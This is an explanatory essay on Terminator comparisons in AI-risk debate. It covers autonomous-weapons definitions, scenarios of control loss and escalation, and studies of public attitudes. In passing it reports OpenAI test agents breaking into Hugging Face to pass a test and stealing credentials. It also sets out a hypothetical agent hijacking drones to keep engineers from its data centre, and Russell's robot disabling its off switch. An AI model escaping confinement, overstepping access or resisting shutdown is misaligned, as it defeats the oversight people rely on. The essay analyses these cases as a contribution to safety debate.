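The three also had different worries. Human Rights Watch feared that armies would use machines lacking human judgement. The Pentagon wanted to avoid "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or objects its commanders did not mean to hit. The Cambridge founders were thinking about machines cleverer than people, which might not be weapons. A newspaper reader could easily have mistaken these worries for a single warning about killer robots.

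The definition has barely changed since that week. The original version, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted, used the term "human operator". The 2023 version uses only "operator", but its glossary defines an operator as a person, so a machine still cannot fill that role.

### The Navy's list of worries

Official writers were mixing the two subjects before 2012. *Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Office of Naval Research, listed the dangers of military robots in one sentence. The list included unclear responsibility for unlawful deaths, "serious malfunction and robots gone wild", enemies who capture or hack robots, and governments that go to war more readily because fewer of their own soldiers would die. It also included robots that refuse a legitimate order or damage trust within a squad by reporting everything its soldiers do.

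Only the cases of robots going wild or refusing orders come close to an uprising, and refusal is an ambiguous sign of one. Lin and colleagues wanted robots to follow the laws of war, so a robot that declined to shoot because it mistook a soldier for a civilian would be disobeying its commander while trying to do what its designers wanted.

Listing these dangers together was reasonable, because a navy buying robots would want to know everything that could go wrong. But the list could lead readers to assume that the dangers have one solution. Better encryption would make robots harder to hack, but it wouldn't settle who goes on trial when a robot kills a civilian.

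Lin and colleagues argued that robots might commit fewer war crimes than people because robots don't panic or take revenge. Their standard was that robots should behave better than human soldiers, which they called a low standard. They were not trying to stop the research, and hoped that dealing with the risks early would prevent a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food. They were surprised that a long Pentagon plan for unmanned systems did not contain the word "ethics".

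### "A Terminator-like reality"

The British note of March 2011 is better known for mentioning *The Terminator*. Its discussion of ethics ends with the question of whether it is already too late to make policy, and whether everyone has embarked on "an incremental and involuntary journey towards a Terminator-like reality".

The sentence is a question rather than an official forecast, and the note's preface says that the note does not describe a consensus. The paragraph that contains the question also says that robots cannot hate, and that anger could not drive one to commit a massacre like the one American troops carried out at My Lai in Vietnam.

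The note describes armies handing decisions to machines one at a time, because machines are faster and one operator can then supervise several aircraft. This is also quite unlike the film, in which Skynet suddenly turns on people, and closer to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025. The machines stay obedient throughout, but people may find it increasingly hard to take the decisions back.

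Another worry in the note is that ordinary politicians with obedient machines may resort to war sooner if drones remove the danger to their own country's forces. The note suggests that this may already have been happening in Pakistan and Yemen, where the United States would probably have used less force without drones. It also gives the opposing argument, that commanders have a duty to protect their own people and that nobody objects to bomb-disposal robots.

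General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum". He asked what would happen when a machine that could kill people was also powered by AI, and how anyone would know what was in its mind, if it had one. The first question applies to any advanced autonomous weapon. The second is about misalignment, because people would need to know a machine's mind mainly if it might pursue goals they had not given it. Selva was right that one machine could pose both problems, but calling them one conundrum makes it harder to see that an army could solve either without solving the other. Under the 2023 directive, the vice-chairman is one of the officials who must approve new autonomous weapons.

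### A definition that covered no existing aircraft

The British note also shows how a problem can be defined away. It reserved "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", which would be "in effect, self-aware" and understand its situation as well as a person does. It classed everything else as automated, however complicated its rules. By this standard, the note concluded, no unmanned aircraft in service or in development was autonomous.

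Suppose that an air force programs a drone to search a valley and bomb any tank it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but an automated one under the British definition, because it follows rules and doesn't understand why anybody wants the tanks destroyed. The note said that letting an aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors would be only a small technical step, and would be entirely legal if the aircraft could apply the laws of war. A government using the British definition could take that step and still truthfully say that it had no autonomous weapons.

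The distinction rests on the idea that if a machine follows known rules, its output should be predictable, so lawyers can review it before anyone uses it. But the note says that predictability probably falls as missions and surroundings become more complex. A drone with a million rules may be no easier to predict than one that thinks for itself. The note also departs from its own definition a few pages later, when it calls C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, an autonomous weapon.

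British doctrine still used the definition in 2017. The following year, a House of Lords committee on AI complained that it was out of step with the definitions of most other governments, and asked the Ministry of Defence to bring it into line. The ministry did not replace it with an American-style one. In 2023 another Lords committee, in *Proceed with Caution*, was surprised to find that the government had no working definition of autonomous weapons. The government argued that a narrow definition could soon become out of date. That is a fair criticism of its earlier definition, but officials without one will find it hard to say which weapons need special care.

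AI has also come close to meeting the British definition. In 2011, the note reported that most estimates put artificial intelligence, as opposed to clever automation, 5 to 15 years away. An AI agent in 2026 can take an instruction such as "find out why sales fell in Leeds", work out what the person wants and choose how to do it, which is a good part of understanding higher-level intent. The definition once covered no existing system, but it might soon cover a drone that takes orders in plain English, though people would still argue about whether the drone was self-aware.

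The British definition suits a discussion of uprisings better than one of weapons, because a machine that rebelled would need to form plans and understand what people were trying to do. The American definition was more useful for the weapons that armies were buying, because it depends only on whether a person chose the target.

### A weapon that keeps firing at the wrong targets

Suppose an army sends a drone to destroy tanks, and the drone's software mistakes buses for tanks. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, studies this kind of failure. It defines a loss of effective control as a situation in which a system no longer behaves as its operator intends. By that definition, the army has lost control of the drone once it attacks a bus. The drone is not rebelling, though, because its goal is still the one the army gave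 it.

The damage depends largely on how long the error goes uncorrected. Suppose the drone carries 20 small missiles and fires one a minute, always at buses. If an operator has to approve each shot, they may approve the first by mistake, see the result and refuse the second. If the operator can only interrupt the drone, and takes just over four minutes to realise what is happening, it will have fired five. If nobody is watching, it will fire all 20.

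| Type of control | Wrong shots by one drone | Wrong shots by 100 drones with the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| The drone waits for approval before each shot | 1 | 100 |
| An operator watches and can interrupt | 5 | 500 |
| Nobody can intervene | 20 | 2,000 |

Scharre worried most about the last column. One person's mistake doesn't usually lead everyone else in the army to make it at the same moment, but copies of a program can all fail together. He warned of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side because of hacking, enemy trickery, a software error or an unexpected feature of the surroundings. Testing can make such accidents rarer, but in his view it can never rule them out, because a complex system can encounter more situations than anyone could test.

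A mass fratricide would look exactly like an uprising to the soldiers under attack. A good way to tell them apart is to ask whether the machine would stop if the order reached it. A faulty drone would stop, or would at least have no reason not to, while a rebellious one would ignore the order or perhaps pretend to obey. The rougher test of whether anyone could call the machines off does not work well here, because many autonomous weapons are meant to operate without a radio link, which the enemy may jam. Nobody can call off such a drone after launch, even when it is doing what its owners want.

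Investigators could apply this test to a captured drone in a workshop, though they might have to wait until after the battle. Many precautions would help in both cases. The directive requires a weapon to keep to the area and time its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask for instructions. It also requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Physical limits are more dependable than either rule, because a drone with 40 minutes of battery cannot operate for long on its own.

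### Two automated forces that escalate

A war between automated forces could begin even if every machine followed its instructions. Suppose two countries each have a system that responds to any attack within ten seconds by firing twice as many missiles as the enemy fired. If one side launches a missile by mistake, the tenth round of retaliation will come within 100 seconds and contain 1,024 missiles. An official who needs five minutes to find out what is happening will be too late to prevent this escalation.

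Real forces would run short of missiles and would probably not follow such a foolish rule. But Scharre lists unintended escalation in a crisis as a possible result of accidents with autonomous weapons. He also explains that supervision may not help, because an operator with the authority to interrupt a machine still needs time to notice the problem, understand it and choose a remedy.

Financial markets have already had a milder version of the escalation that autonomous weapons could cause. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to the market and to each other. An automatic five-second pause at a Chicago exchange helped stop the fall. Two hostile armies have nothing like an exchange that can halt everybody at once, and each would be reluctant to pause first in case the other carried on.

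In this case the distinction between an uprising and autonomous weapons is less clear. As in an uprising, nobody intends the war and both governments have lost control of events, but each machine is following its orders. Making the machines more obedient would not help, and neither would giving them safer aims if their aim was already to defend the country. The two governments would have to slow their systems down, or agree in advance on a signal that made both stop.

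It would be misleading to call a war between two countries' machines an uprising, because the machines on each side are fighting for the people who own them. Such a war belongs with autonomous weapons, although it could be worse than many uprisings. If the two countries had nuclear weapons, it could kill more people than a revolt by every robot now in existence.

### An AI agent that takes control of armed drones

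Suppose an AI agent breaks into a military network and takes command of 500 armed drones. If a person told it to, this is a hijacking, like the attacks with civilian robots that RAND imagined. If the agent uses the drones for a purpose of its own, such as stopping engineers from reaching the data centre where it runs, this is an uprising.

A rogue AI agent would not need autonomous weapons. It could fly ordinary remote-controlled drones by taking the pilots' place on the radio link, and these might be easier to steal. A drone that accepts no orders after launch is hard to hijack, though also hard to recall. Keeping a person in control of every shot, as opponents of autonomous weapons want, requires a communication link that an intruder could exploit. Encryption can protect the link, so this risk is not a good reason to give up human control, but a ban on autonomous weapons would not keep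 armed machines away from a rogue agent.

The Pentagon's directive would cover the stolen drones but not the software agent that stole them, so the officials who review the drones would never have examined the agent. The drones are within its scope because it lists cyber-attacks among the causes of failure and requires protection against tampering. If the agent began as a military hacking program, it would fall under the exclusion for cyber weapons, and if it began in a company's laboratory, it would not be a weapon at all.

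AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, so the first step is no longer hypothetical, although military networks should be harder to enter and none of those agents was looking for weapons. Scharre mentioned this larger danger only in a footnote to his 2016 report. He wrote that a machine with general intelligence might avoid the stupid mistakes of today's weapons because it could consider the wider context, but that it could bring "potentially more serious challenges". He referred readers to Nick Bostrom and returned to weapons, which was a sensible way to keep the report to a manageable length at the time. Officials can't separate the two subjects so easily when the same armed forces are buying both drones and AI agents.

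The distinction between the two risks is most useful for questions of blame and law, which depend on what people intended. It is less useful to engineers, because a drone's off switch has to work whether the drone is faulty, stolen or rebellious, and its designer may not know which until afterwards.

### What armies were using by late 2026

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist", referring to weapons more capable than defensive guns such as Phalanx. Ten years later, an Amnesty International official called them "no longer a hypothetical future threat", citing growing reports that armed forces were testing and deploying them. Her remark appears in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a statement by three groups campaigning for a treaty.

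It is hard to say how often armies have used autonomous weapons. Citing Reuters, Al Bayan reports that forces in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East are fighting with weapons that rely on AI to varying degrees. That description includes drones that use AI only to navigate. Wreckage may not show whether a pilot or a program chose the target. The drone's software records might, but armies have little reason to publish them.

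The best-known examples, Lavender and The Gospel, are not autonomous weapons by either definition. Journalists have reported that Israel's army used these two systems to list people and places in Gaza as possible targets. Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026) warns against automatically confusing such systems with weapons that attack by themselves, since they only help to identify targets. It also mentions the risk that operators will approve a computer's recommendations without properly checking them. If an officer approved every name within a few seconds, the software would be doing most of the choosing even though a person officially chose each target.

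American policy is moving towards more autonomy. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. According to the new text, the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements could be true, because the doctrine is about future wars and the official was describing the present.

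On 5 June, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best available guide to American policy.

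Rules for military AI may matter less than the people who apply them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, which surveyed officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. The uncertainty about monitoring is still a concern, because monitoring is how an army would notice a weapon attacking the wrong targets or pursuing aims of its own.

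The Pentagon is creating an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set the deadlines two months after Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty already has protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements that a new agreement might contain, and in November the member states met in Geneva to decide what to do with those elements.

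Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. According to Al Bayan, about 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, arguing that the existing laws of war were enough. The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could block the proposal.

On 21 November, the delegates accepted a compromise under which they will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument and decide its legal form once they have a text. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate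 to negotiate one. The UN secretary-general had wanted governments to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The decision is progress because governments have moved from discussing whether to write rules to writing them. It may not change much on the battlefield, though, because the countries that resisted binding rules include some of the most advanced military powers, and they can use the same veto in 2028. Some observers want supporters to negotiate outside the convention if that happens. Governments negotiated a treaty on anti-personnel mines this way in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

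The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects nobody can predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on targets, area and time, and a requirement for an effective off switch. That requirement would also be useful against rebellious machines, although delegates are not meeting to discuss that risk. The rules would apply only to weapons, so they would not cover an AI agent loose in a company's computers unless it gained control of a weapon such as a drone.

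## Whether the Terminator comparison misleads

A British defence note and an American general both referred to *The Terminator* when discussing drones, and journalists have used it for almost every other danger from AI. Many researchers wish the comparisons would stop. Some say the film makes people think dangerous machines must be conscious and malicious. Others say it makes people picture humanoid soldiers instead of software, or makes a serious claim easy to laugh at. These critics include both people who think AI could wipe out humanity and people who think the idea is nonsense.

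### Consciousness and malice

Stuart Russell has described an imaginary coffee robot that disables its off switch without any ill will. In 2019 he told Danny Fortson of *The Times* of London that he would not do an interview "until you agree not to put a Terminator on it". Fortson admitted at the end of his article that a review of Russell's book had recently appeared with a Terminator beside it.

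Russell also told Fortson that if someone gave him a trillion dollars to build a conscious machine, he would give it back, because he would have no idea where to start. But neither he nor the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, thinks a machine would have to be conscious to take over. The institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* criticizes news stories in which robots rise up because they have become conscious or evil. It points out that a heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to the person it is chasing, and that people will flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam even though they don't hate ants.

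Kerstin Dautenhahn, a roboticist at the University of Waterloo in Canada, agrees about malice but draws the opposite conclusion. "Robots are not evil," she told Agence France-Presse for an article that TRT World published as *Contemplating the impact*, and she thought AI unlikely to give them a desire to kill all humans. This is a good answer to the fear of a hateful robot, but it doesn't address the fear that robots could harm people without malice, as people harm ants.

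Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of AI, objects to portraying AI as alien as well as malicious. In *The Observer*, Bryson (2015) said she disliked hearing that AI was going to take over, and added that "it's wrong to think of it as alien". Four years later, in BBC News' *Why Terminator: Dark Fate is sending a shudder through AI labs*, she called AI "just a technology that people use to do things". She wanted journalists to illustrate their stories with pictures of the cubicles of the people who develop it.

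The July 2026 incident at OpenAI partly supports her view. People chose to run the test without many of the usual safeguards, so a photograph of their cubicles would have been apt. But the incident is also some evidence against her view, because none of them had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

### Humanoid soldiers

The Future of Life Institute says its main concern is intelligence with the wrong goals, which would need only an internet connection to cause trouble. It could make money on the financial markets and pay people who did not know what they were working for. The institute is right about how a takeover might start, though keeping power would probably still require robots.

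Pictures of military AI have a similar problem. AIhub's *Visuals of AI in the military domain* (2024) describes the usual stock images, in which white or metallic humanoids hold weapons, press nuclear buttons or march in ranks with angry faces, and suggests that the phrase "killer robots" encourages such images. TRT World reported that even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots thinks the idea in *The Terminator* is unlikely to become real in the coming decades, "if ever at all".

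A humanoid soldier like the Terminator is still a poor guide to where the danger lies, but it is a less misleading picture of what machines can do than it used to be. In 2019 Yoshua Bengio told BBC News that the best AI systems could not control the body of a mouse. In 2026 a humanoid robot picked car parts for Mercedes-Benz.

It is also unclear how often the press uses such pictures. In 2012, one reader checked 16 stories about a robot uprising and found a Terminator picture in half of them. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (2025) examined 818 images that six German print publications ran with articles on AI in 2019 and in 2022–23, and found that people appeared more prominently than robots. These findings are compatible, because most articles on AI are not about an uprising.

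Pictures of the Terminator may be most common where researchers object to them most. In March 2026, The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* reported that the European Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot AI models evading human oversight. A picture of the Terminator's metal skull appeared above the article.

### A serious claim that is easy to laugh at

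Kelsey Piper, a journalist who writes about AI risk, said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on the subject. She said that people who imagine robots that come to deeply loathe humanity and arrive with guns will naturally find the idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI, had said in 2018 that people on every side were annoyed with journalists who put the Terminator on every article. The blogger skluug quoted them both in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), mainly to disagree with them.

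Researchers who doubt the risk worry that *The Terminator* makes people too afraid of AI. BBC News compared the film to *Jaws*, which gave many people a mistaken fear of sharks. Edward Grefenstette, then a research scientist at Facebook, told the BBC that an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen".

Piper thought the film made people too relaxed about AI, while the BBC's researchers thought it made them too frightened. Both could be right about different people, since an engineer might dismiss an article that worries her neighbour. But the film can't make the average person both more and less afraid, and neither side offered any measurements.

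### The case for the comparison

The journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had interviewed Piper for the podcast, took skluug's side a month later. In *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022), he recommended Skynet, but not the androids, as an introduction to the subject. He and skluug claim several similarities between the films and the real worry, some more convincing than others.

The most general similarity between the films and the research is the premise that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves, and that it may not share their goals. *R.U.R.* and many other stories share this premise, so it is a reason to stop dismissing science fiction, but not to choose *The Terminator* in particular. That is probably enough for skluug, who thinks experts make listeners feel stupid by rejecting a perfectly good starting point.

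The likeness in motive is more interesting, because Skynet does not loathe humanity as Piper's robots do. In the first film, Kyle Reese says it "saw all people as a threat". In the second, its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. As skluug points out, this is much closer to an instrumental goal than to hatred.

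The complaint about consciousness still applies, though, because Skynet becomes self-aware just before the operators panic. The script also doesn't explain why Skynet wanted to stay switched on. Yglesias's explanation is that it could not achieve its goals if it were dead, but Zador and LeCun could just as well reply that the writers had given a computer an animal's fear of death. HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a better example. In skluug's account, HAL turns on the crew because it thinks their plan to shut it down would jeopardise the mission.

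Yglesias adds that Skynet had some kind of instruction to eliminate threats and applied it to everybody. That would be a clear case of misalignment, but it is largely his own reading. Reese says only that people had trusted the defence computers "to run it all".

In his newsletter, Slow Boring, Yglesias also praises the films for their politics. In the second film, Sarah Connor tries to prevent the war by destroying the research that leads to Skynet. In the third, she turns out to have only delayed it. Yglesias thinks this is realistic, because armed forces afraid of their rivals will not abandon a useful technology after one act of sabotage. He concludes that somebody has to work out how to build a safe system, since a ban in one country would only give another the lead.

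The pressure he describes is real, judging by the revised American targeting doctrine. But the agents that broke out in 2026 came from companies that were competing for customers as well as military contracts. Countries could also agree on limits without any of them disarming unilaterally, though the talks in Geneva suggest that agreement might come slowly.

The films differ most from the real worry once the war begins. People and machines fight on roughly equal terms, and skluug suspects there would be no film otherwise. If a real AI were far cleverer than people, skluug says, the risk would be "worse than Terminator". Someone who learned about the risk from the films could reasonably think that brave people with guns would have a good chance after the machines attacked. Most researchers who worry about a takeover doubt this, so they want to prevent one beforehand.

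Some attempts to contrast the film with real AI risk have gone wrong too. Dylan Matthews argued in Vox that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than *The Terminator*, citing two scenarios by Paul Christiano. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that he had meant power over resources in general, with control of the military as a central example. That scenario was therefore more like the film than Matthews had thought. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, however, is nothing like the film.

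Both defenders think films could help win public support. skluug cites a precedent from the philosopher Toby Ord, who connected the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with political support for tracking asteroids. But the news had also covered a comet hitting Jupiter, so it is hard to say how much the films contributed. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

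Yglesias's weakest argument is that worried researchers should embrace the films because complacent ones find them annoying. The complacent researchers may be annoyed because the films are wrong. He is more careful about the value of publicity, and says he isn't sure it matters much whether the public understands AI risk.

The two sides are close in practice. Yglesias imagines a stranger asking a safety researcher whether the job is like *The Terminator*. The researcher answers "Basically!" and then explains that nobody is worried about androids with shotguns. Piper would say no and then explain much the same thing. They disagree mostly about whether to start with yes or no, and an experiment could test which works better.

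### What experiments have found

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, tested a related question in a 2018 study, which they summarised for Good Authority, a political science site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half of the sample answered the film questions first, so they had just been thinking about science fiction when they reached the weapons questions. The researchers also tested whether the label "killer robots" changed people's answers.

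Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more so if they had answered the film questions first, but this was true only of the most devoted fans.

The comparison between the two halves is good evidence that reminding people of films does little to change their views on weapons. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the films themselves, because people in both halves had been watching them for years. The finding about science fiction fans is harder to interpret, because they were not randomly assigned to be fans and may differ from other people in other ways. People can also oppose a weapon without fearing that machines will rebel.

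Other research on these weapons also suggests that names matter less than people suppose. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that support for a ban campaign was the same whether she called it the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots or described it more neutrally. But Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, reported in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary.

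A newer experiment found something similar for AI in general. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles to read and questioned them before and after. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version that referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another pair of versions dealt with recommendation systems, such as the one that chooses videos on YouTube. Of the 815 people in the final sample, 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead.

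The human-like wording made little or no difference to people's views, including their views on whether humans might lose control of AI. The articles about catastrophe changed views substantially and also led readers to describe AI in more human terms. This counts against the idea that loose language about thinking machines is what frightens people.

Wording may matter more for narrower questions. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) had 862 people in Germany read about a medical chatbot. Readers trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress rather than risk, and more still when it described the chatbot as precise instead of warm. In a second experiment, with 868 people, an article about progress improved opinions of a chatbot indirectly, by making readers less afraid. The effects were modest in both experiments.

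In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or technology. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. For many, the first image of a bad future came from *The Terminator*. About a third used films as shorthand, including one who answered, "Like the Matrix!"

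The students rarely took the films as predictions, but they thought milder versions of the same problems could be real. Their views don't fit Piper's fear or the BBC's particularly well. They had much more trouble imagining a good future, and could suggest little beyond better hospitals and safer streets. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but the interviews suggest that a film can shape how people imagine the danger without convincing them that its plot will happen.

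### What nobody has measured

None of these studies gave people the same article about loss of control with and without a Terminator picture. Such a study could test all three complaints by asking readers whether they took the article seriously, whether they thought the AI had to be conscious or have a body, and what they wanted governments to do.

An experiment that pays everyone to read to the end would still miss a picture's effect on how many people choose to read the article. BBC News ended its article on misleading pictures by asking whether readers would have clicked on it without the killer robot. Suppose a plain photograph attracts 1,000 readers and 20% of them, or 200 people, come away taking the risk seriously. If a picture of the Terminator attracts 2,000 readers and persuades only 12%, that is 240 people. The article would be less convincing with the Terminator but would still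 persuade more people.

The effects of years of exposure are even harder to study, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge. Little research exists even on how a single talk changes people's minds about existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March, was partly meant to fill that gap, though people who go to a talk on AI risk may be unusually ready to listen.

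### "Skynet Day" and the "Terminator scenario"

In July 2026, an Associated Press article carried by the Washington radio station WTOP applied the comparison to a real event. It called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July, when the public was learning how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The article said that Skynet now looked "more like a forecast", but that the Skynet of the films was "not at hand".

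The Terminator label quickly conveyed the important point that AI had left a place its makers thought was closed and done something nobody had asked it to do. Most of the label's other associations were wrong.

| | Skynet in the films | OpenAI's agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | One military network | Hundreds of separate agents, in a company's test |
| Motive | To survive | To pass the test |
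| Being switched off | It starts a war to prevent this | Some agents ended their own runs early |
| How it began | At 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 | With signs that OpenAI noticed in May and understood in July |
| Harm | Three billion deaths | Stolen access and passwords, and no deaths |

The comparison may mislead most about how an uprising begins. A name like "Skynet Day" suggests that people will know to the minute when control has been lost. OpenAI's discovery was much slower, and anyone waiting for a Judgment Day could overlook a problem that builds up in log files.

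The Associated Press also used the film to connect the break-in with Lavender and The Gospel, the Israeli targeting systems, and with General Selva's "Terminator conundrum". Those examples concern how armies choose to use software that works as instructed. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI's agents and Israel's target lists were the same problem. The article also described technology advancing "until it becomes self-aware", the idea that Russell and the Future of Life Institute have been trying to dispel.

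On 5 October, Euronews' *The 'Terminator scenario'* (2026) asked Reinhard Karger of the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence how realistic an AI apocalypse was. According to Newmoney, a Greek business site that retold the interview, Karger thought a catastrophic escape could not be ruled out. In his scenario, a powerful system gets onto the internet and interferes with other systems, and the electricity fails. Then card payments stop, food runs short and unrest follows. The scenario involves no robots, war or malice, and the harm is a side effect of somebody misjudging what the system could do or what they had asked it to do.

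Karger said this would not necessarily be the end of humanity. He added that restoring the electricity might not solve the problem, because the AI would still be in storage and could start again.

Euronews had done more or less what Yglesias recommends, using the film to raise the question and an expert to correct the details. This works for people who read the interview, but those who saw only the headline saw "Terminator" and "apocalypse", neither of which Karger had predicted.

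### What polls can show

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That figure combines mild unease with severe worry, and people can be concerned about something without expecting it to happen.

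The complaint that *The Terminator* has made the whole subject laughable is less convincing given that nearly three-quarters of the public are concerned about it. The film may still put off engineers and officials, who are a small part of any national poll but may have more influence on what gets done.

The poll cannot show that films caused the concern. Almost everyone in the United States has come across the Terminator, so there is no comparable group of Americans who haven't. The concern could also have come from the break-in at Hugging Face two months before the poll, or from well-known scientists, who had been warning about extinction for years. Even if viewers of science fiction were more worried than other people, the reason might be that worried people like those films more.

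A rise in concern over the past few years would be hard to attribute to The Terminator, which came out in 1984, because AI itself has changed a great deal in those years. Pollsters would learn more by surveying the same people before and after the next Terminator film and comparing those who saw it with those who didn't, although people who choose to see it may already differ from those who don't.

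## Whether the subject draws attention away from present harms

Critics say that talk of robot uprisings and extinction takes attention away from the present harms of AI, which include discrimination, surveillance, fraud and deaths in war. Nearly three-quarters of Americans are at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and this may leave them less concerned about the damage it already does. The Boston Globe's *AI’s future worries us. So does AI’s present* (2023) gives the example of Randal Quran Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail because a facial recognition system had wrongly identified him as a purse thief in a state he had never visited.

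### The objection in three premises

The objection has three premises:

1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Work on extreme AI risk takes some of them away from present harms.
3. Present harms deserve them more.

The middle premise is a stronger claim than it looks. If a donor to research on uprisings would otherwise have bought a yacht, the donation has taken nothing from Reid.

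The best-known statement of the objection is a 2023 editorial in Nature, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal complained that doomsday talk was dominating debates about AI, encouraging countries to race each other and letting a narrow group of executives and technologists lead the conversation. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued much the same in Scientific American that year.

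Some people who worry about extinction have made the objection easier to believe. In 2023 an interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, why he had not spoken up when Timnit Gebru, who studied bias in AI, lost her job at Google in 2020. According to The Boston Globe, he replied that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over.

Gebru and Bender still hold that the subject draws attention away from present harms. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* summarises a CNN interview from late 2026 in which Gebru said that hypothetical stories about autonomous machines push discrimination and the concentration of power into the background. The Seattle Focal's *AI Hype Distracts from Real Harms as Anthropic Goes Public* (20 November 2026) reports Bender's warning that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks.

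The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues more harshly that fear of runaway machines helps people avoid thinking about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters", such as Lavender, the Israeli system that listed possible targets in Gaza.

### What alarming headlines do to people's concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, they recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines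 in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved people's average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | February, 3,000 people | May, 3,000 people | June, 4,800 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12, may be chance |
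| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36, may be chance | +0.07, may be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, may be chance |

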